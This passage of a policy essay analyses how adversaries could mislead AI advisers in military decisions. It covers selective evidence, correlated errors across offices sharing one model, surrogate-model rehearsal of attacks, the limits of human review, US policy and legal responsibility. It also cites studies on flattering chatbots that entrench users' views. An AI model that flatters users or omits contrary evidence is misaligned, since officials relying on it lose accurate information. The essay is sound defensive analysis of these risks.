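Language models may add to the problem through the way they address people. Defense One (2026) describes two studies from early that year. Wharton researchers found that users of language models spent less and less time scrutinising the results, a pattern they call "cognitive surrender". Princeton researchers found that flattering chatbots gave users false confidence and isolated them in opinions they already held. Neither study focused on intelligence analysts, but if the findings apply to them, a state will find it easiest to mislead officials towards a conclusion they already favour, as the Allies did with the Germans before Normandy.

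### What a human reviewer can check

Governments often respond to worries about military AI by promising a human in the loop, a person who must approve the system's recommendation. If an attacker has misled the system, the protection this provides depends on what that person can see.

A reviewer can check whether the conclusion follows from the evidence shown and whether each cited source contains what the adviser attributes to it. These checks catch bad reasoning and invented sources. Reviewers will find it harder to check whether a genuine source is true, and harder still to notice evidence that the adviser left out.

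An invented case shows why omissions matter so much. An official thinks there is a 10% chance that a ship carries weapons parts, or odds of 1 to 9. The full file holds nine independent reports. Five of them each double the odds and four each halve them. If the adviser shows only the five, the official calculates

$$\frac{1}{9} \times 2^{5} = \frac{32}{9}, \quad \text{a probability of } 78\%$$

Given all nine reports, the odds are 2 to 9, a probability of 18%. All five reports on the screen are genuine and relevant, so the official could verify every one and still get the wrong answer. An attacker who knows what an adviser tends to select can exploit this without forging anything.

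To check what the AI adviser left out, the reviewer would have to search the file independently, or at least read a random sample of the omitted material. Both take time that the adviser was supposed to save. Asking the adviser for contrary evidence is quicker, but the model that made the first selection would be choosing that evidence too.

The war with Iran shows how little time officials can have to check advice. Air Force Times, citing the Washington Post, reported that US forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. That is about one every 86 seconds. If 100 people each worked a twelve-hour shift reviewing those targets, each target would get about 72 minutes of one person's attention. That could be enough time to look at recent pictures and read a summary, but hardly enough to re-examine the intelligence behind the target.

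Militaries can prepare targets before a war, and the software generated hundreds of that day's strike coordinates, but not all of them. Targets prepared early can become outdated. A US missile hit an Iranian school in late February and killed an estimated 120 children. CNN's sources said that Central Command had created coordinates from outdated intelligence that did not show the school. Investigators also found that the military had missed an analyst's note and that its computer systems did not exchange information, according to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, which summarises a Los Angeles Times report. The strike is evidence about the limits of human review, but it does not establish that an AI system chose the school.

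Air defence can leave even less time. In March 2003 a US Patriot missile battery shot down a British Tornado aircraft near the border of Iraq and Kuwait and killed both crew members. The system had classified the aircraft as an incoming missile. The British inquiry found that the battery's crew had about one minute to decide, and that their training had not focused on recognising false alarms.

Most advice from a language model concerns slower decisions. An official who asks how to respond to a blockade may have days, and can consult diplomats, allies and other intelligence. Human control may still not be enough, even for the most carefully guarded decisions. In a report on AI and nuclear security (NTI, 2025), science advisers at the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a non-profit organisation, raise the concern that a human in the loop of nuclear command may be "necessary but insufficient", because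 new technology can undermine the information on which that person decides. An attack on an AI adviser works this way, corrupting the official's information while leaving the official free to choose.

### When many offices use the same model

Ministries often treat agreement between separate offices as confirmation, which is a mistake if the offices all asked the same model instead of reaching their conclusions independently.

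Suppose that an official starts with a 1% belief that a rival is preparing an attack. Each of three offices would report preparations 90% of the time if they were real and 10% of the time if they weren't, so one report multiplies the odds by nine. If all three report preparations, the official should believe

$$\frac{9^{3}}{9^{3}+99} = 88\% \;\;\text{if the offices err independently}, \qquad \frac{9}{9+99} = 8\% \;\;\text{if they always err together}$$

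The official may be unable to tell from the three reports which figure is right. The reports may have different letterheads and authors, and may all leave out any mention of the model. The use of AI in the ship report was not obvious to the people who acted on it, at least at first.

A shared model also increases the reward for an attack. If 20 offices each have a 10% chance of being misled, an attacker will mislead two on average, whether or not the offices share a model. But the chance of misleading all 20 is 10% if they share a model and respond identically, while there is almost no chance of it if they err independently. A state that wants to shift a whole government's opinion would much prefer that the offices share a model, and it would then have more reason to pay for a good surrogate.

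Real offices fall somewhere in between, since they give a model different instructions and files. Buying from different vendors helps less than officials might hope, as the earlier calculations on model diversity showed. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models and found that, on one public set of test questions, two models that were both wrong gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. If two models guessed at random on questions with four options, they would agree a third of the time when both were wrong. The more accurate models had highly correlated errors even when they came from different companies. These were ordinary mistakes, and a deliberate attack could produce more agreement or less.

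US officials told CNN that different parts of the government use different AI tools and safety standards, and that no single standard exists for verifying what the tools produce. They meant this as a criticism, but the variety of tools, unlike the lack of a verification standard, gives some protection against a shared error. A government could keep several models and still require every report to name the model and sources behind it. An official who receives three matching reports could then see whether they came from different models and sources.

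Sharing one model also has an advantage, because once someone discovers an attack, the vendor can fix the weakness for every office at once, whereas different systems would each need their own test. But someone has to notice the attack first, and offices that all receive the same wrong answer won't see conflicting answers that could alert them.

### The dispute over strategic stability

*Adversarial artificial intelligence*, which RAND Europe published on 29 September 2026 for the British Foreign Office, argues that attacks on military AI could undermine strategic stability, the condition in which rival states have little reason to strike first. It examines the effects on credibility, escalation, trust and attribution. It also argues that earlier work concentrated on AI systems that function properly and paid little attention to enemy disruption.

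The connection to a misled adviser is easiest to see with examples:

- A threat to retaliate loses credibility if a rival believes that it can make the defender's warning system miss an attack.
- A false warning can cause escalation, because a government may respond to an attack that isn't happening.
- Officials who learn of one successful deception may stop trusting accurate warnings, and allies may stop trusting each other's intelligence.
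- If an investigator can't tell an attack from an ordinary error, a government may blame a rival for its own software's mistake or leave a real attack unanswered.

The ship incident shows that the last two could happen in practice. If US forces had boarded the ship and found ordinary cargo, Beijing would have had to decide whether the US had made a mistake or used a pretext. Even if the US had truthfully explained that a chatbot misread some intelligence, Beijing might have taken this as an excuse.

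Kunertova (2026) is less alarmed in *How NATO can integrate AI to prevail in future algorithmic warfare*, a report for the Atlantic Council, a think tank in Washington. She argues that military AI does not create new kinds of vulnerability beyond existing cyber risks. The consequences may be more serious, because interference could affect NATO's ability to see, decide and act under pressure. She also regards people as more vulnerable than the data, algorithms or computers, since they already fall for deceptive emails, suffer from cognitive biases and may lose skills as they delegate more work.

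Kunertova argues that states will decide whether to escalate based on physical damage, casualties and the choice of target, regardless of AI involvement. Experts at a workshop in Washington ranked possible responses to an imagined attack by AI-enabled drones in the Baltic region. They preferred diplomacy and electronic warfare, followed by conventional strikes, and considered a nuclear response politically unacceptable.

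The workshop is weak evidence about what happens when an adviser is misled, because its participants knew what had happened and only had to choose a response. An attack on an adviser changes what officials believe has happened, so a government with a sensible threshold for escalation may wrongly think that an enemy has crossed it. In the ship case, US forces prepared to act although nothing had happened.

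RAND and the Atlantic Council disagree less than their headlines suggest. Kunertova also warns that compressed timelines could lead to miscalculation, and that complex AI systems will make foreign interference hard to distinguish from an accident. They still disagree about whether the threat is new. Kunertova is right that states have long deceived each other's analysts and broken into each other's networks, but a comparison with cyber risks leaves out an attacker's ability to rehearse a deception thousands of times on a similar model without touching the defender's network. Her position will look stronger if deceptions rehearsed this way turn out to work poorly against real AI advisers.

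### Why governments might use the adviser anyway

Officials working without an AI adviser also make fatal mistakes. In 1988 the US cruiser Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner, killing all 290 people on board. Kahn and colleagues present this as a case of algorithm aversion, in which the ship's Aegis combat system correctly identified the aircraft as civilian and the crew rejected its output. The US Navy's inquiry supports the narrower claim that the system correctly recorded the aircraft climbing and transmitting a civilian code, while the crew believed it was descending towards them and transmitting a military one.

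The same holds for the school in Iran if the investigators' findings are right. Software that searched every database for notes about a target might have found the one that people missed. It is unsafe to rely instead on a tired analyst who has 72 minutes and several incompatible systems.

AI systems also save a great deal of labour. Kahn and colleagues cite research by Emelia Probasco which found that twenty people in the Army's 18th Airborne Corps, using Maven, performed comparably to a targeting cell that had needed more than 2,000 in the 2003 Iraq war. The comparison covers the speed and volume of work, but not how often each group was wrong.

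Whether an adviser is worth the risk depends on how often someone attacks it. Let $h$ be the error rate of officials working alone, $a$ their error rate with an adviser that nobody is attacking, $r$ their error rate when someone attacks it, and $q$ the share of decisions under attack. If the attack would not have misled officials working alone, the adviser reduces errors as long as

$$(1-q)\,a + q\,r < h$$

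With invented rates of 5% for $h$, 2% for $a$ and 60% for $r$, the adviser reduces errors unless an enemy attacks more than about one decision in 19. That margin is comfortable for an office that handles thousands of routine questions. But a state would choose when to attack, and an error does more damage in a crisis. If an error under attack is ten times as harmful, the adviser stops being worthwhile once about one decision in 200 is attacked.

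The case for AI advisers is strongest for frequent decisions that officials can reverse, such as planning supplies or sorting documents. It is much weaker for a rare decision about whether to fight, where an enemy has the most to gain and officials have few past results to judge the adviser by. Even there, an adviser could be useful for listing objections to a plan that people have already drafted, because those people would have formed a view before seeing its answer.

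### American rules and proposed changes

The Pentagon's Directive 3000.09 requires that autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons let people exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but it does not cover decision-support systems. By October 2024, the United States and nearly 60 other countries had endorsed a non-binding political declaration on military AI that urges states to train personnel to understand the limits of AI systems and be less prone to automation bias. In November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that people should control the decision to use nuclear weapons, but their agreement did not address what information those people should rely on.

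In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced an "Artificial Intelligence Acceleration Strategy", which aims to give all the department's personnel leading models "at all classification levels", as quoted in Hindustan Times. A source familiar with current policies told CNN that there was "no real guidance" on how a human in the loop would prevent civilian deaths or attacks on friendly forces. Congress has required a Pentagon team to develop a standard framework for assessing AI models, but it was unfinished when Rosen and Anderson-Samways wrote their memo for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS).

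The memo proposes that the Pentagon extend the directive to decision-support systems. A named person in the chain of command would be accountable for each engagement in which AI generated the target or recommended lethal force. People would carefully review every AI-generated target at each stage, and lawyers would review the systems as a means of warfare. The memo also calls for more testing in realistic simulated conditions, purchasing standards that require resistance to manipulation, and training for commanders and technical staff as well as operators.

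The proposed careful review at every stage would be hard to carry out at 1,000 targets a day. The Pentagon would have to hire many more reviewers or strike fewer targets. If the rule allowed neither, officials would sign off on targets without properly reviewing them. Naming an accountable person has a similar weakness if that person sees only the evidence the adviser selected.

IAPS also wants systems to keep logs and a readable record of the model's reasoning. These would help investigators more than the official making the decision, because the recorded reasoning may look convincing even if the model has misread an altered photograph. A log of the question, the documents and the model version would let investigators rerun the case and see which input caused the error. Such a log of the ship query would at least have let them look for a planted document.

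*AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024), from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), traces automation bias to users, technical design and organisations. It recommends qualification standards that ensure users understand a system, consistent design of controls and displays, and regular reviews of an organisation's policies as the technology changes. One case study compares the Army's use of Patriot with the Navy's use of Aegis, and argues that differences in doctrine and training affected how much crews relied on automation.

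These measures suit the ship case quite well. A qualified analyst would have checked the manifest, and a display could have kept the chatbot's claim attached to its sources when the analyst turned it into a report. The measures do less against an attacker who gives a well-trained analyst a false document that looks genuine. Detecting that deception requires independent sources, so Kunertova's advice that NATO diversify its early-warning systems and rehearse with secondary ones is useful. Her suggestion that NATO delegate authority in advance for decisions under time pressure is riskier. It prevents paralysis, but it also removes a stage where someone might have noticed the error.

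### Who is responsible when a deceived system harms civilians

Suppose an army's targeting software mistakes a bus for a missile launcher because the enemy has tampered with its input, and the army destroys the bus. The law of armed conflict puts most duties on the side that conducts an attack, but it is hard to decide which side conducted this one. The side that did must do everything feasible to verify that its target is military and take precautions to limit harm to civilians.

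In *Is Wearing These Sunglasses an Attack?* (2024), the legal scholar Jonathan Kwik proposes a test based on foreseeable harm for when the attacker's legal responsibilities should pass from the user of the system to the author of the countermeasure. The title refers to a combatant who puts on glasses patterned to confuse a machine and wonders whether this counts as an attack.

Ordinary camouflage and decoys are lawful ruses of war. A soldier who paints a tank so that software overlooks it is hiding, and an enemy who then fires at the wrong place remains responsible for where they fired. But someone who designed a pattern to make the software identify a school bus as a launcher could foresee who would die, and on Kwik's test that is a strong reason to treat the designer as an attacker.

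Many cases would fall between these two. A state might put dummy launchers near a road, expecting the enemy to waste missiles on them, while knowing that civilians sometimes use the road. The judgement would depend on how likely the harm was and how much the state knew. A foreseeable deception also should not fully excuse the system's user. An army that knows its software is easy to fool, and fires without checking an available second picture, has arguably failed in its own duty to verify the target.

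Testing an attack on a surrogate model could change what a court would regard as foreseeable. If a state has tried a pattern 1,000 times on a similar model, and the model labelled a bus as a launcher in most of those tests, the state can't easily claim to be surprised when the real system makes the same mistake. Its test records would be evidence against it, if anyone obtained them. The state could reply that attacks often fail to transfer between models and that it couldn't have known how the real system would respond, but this defence is weaker the more closely the surrogate matches the real system.

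Responsibility is harder to assign when the deceived system is an AI adviser, because an official can reject a misleading recommendation, whereas a missile that follows a false target involves few further choices. The more freely the official could have chosen, the stronger the case for holding the official's government responsible. Automation bias, the time available and the adviser's selection of evidence all affect that freedom. If the deception takes place in peacetime, as it might with a staged diplomatic crisis, the law of armed conflict doesn't yet apply, and a test designed for attacks during a war can't be used to determine who is to blame for starting one.
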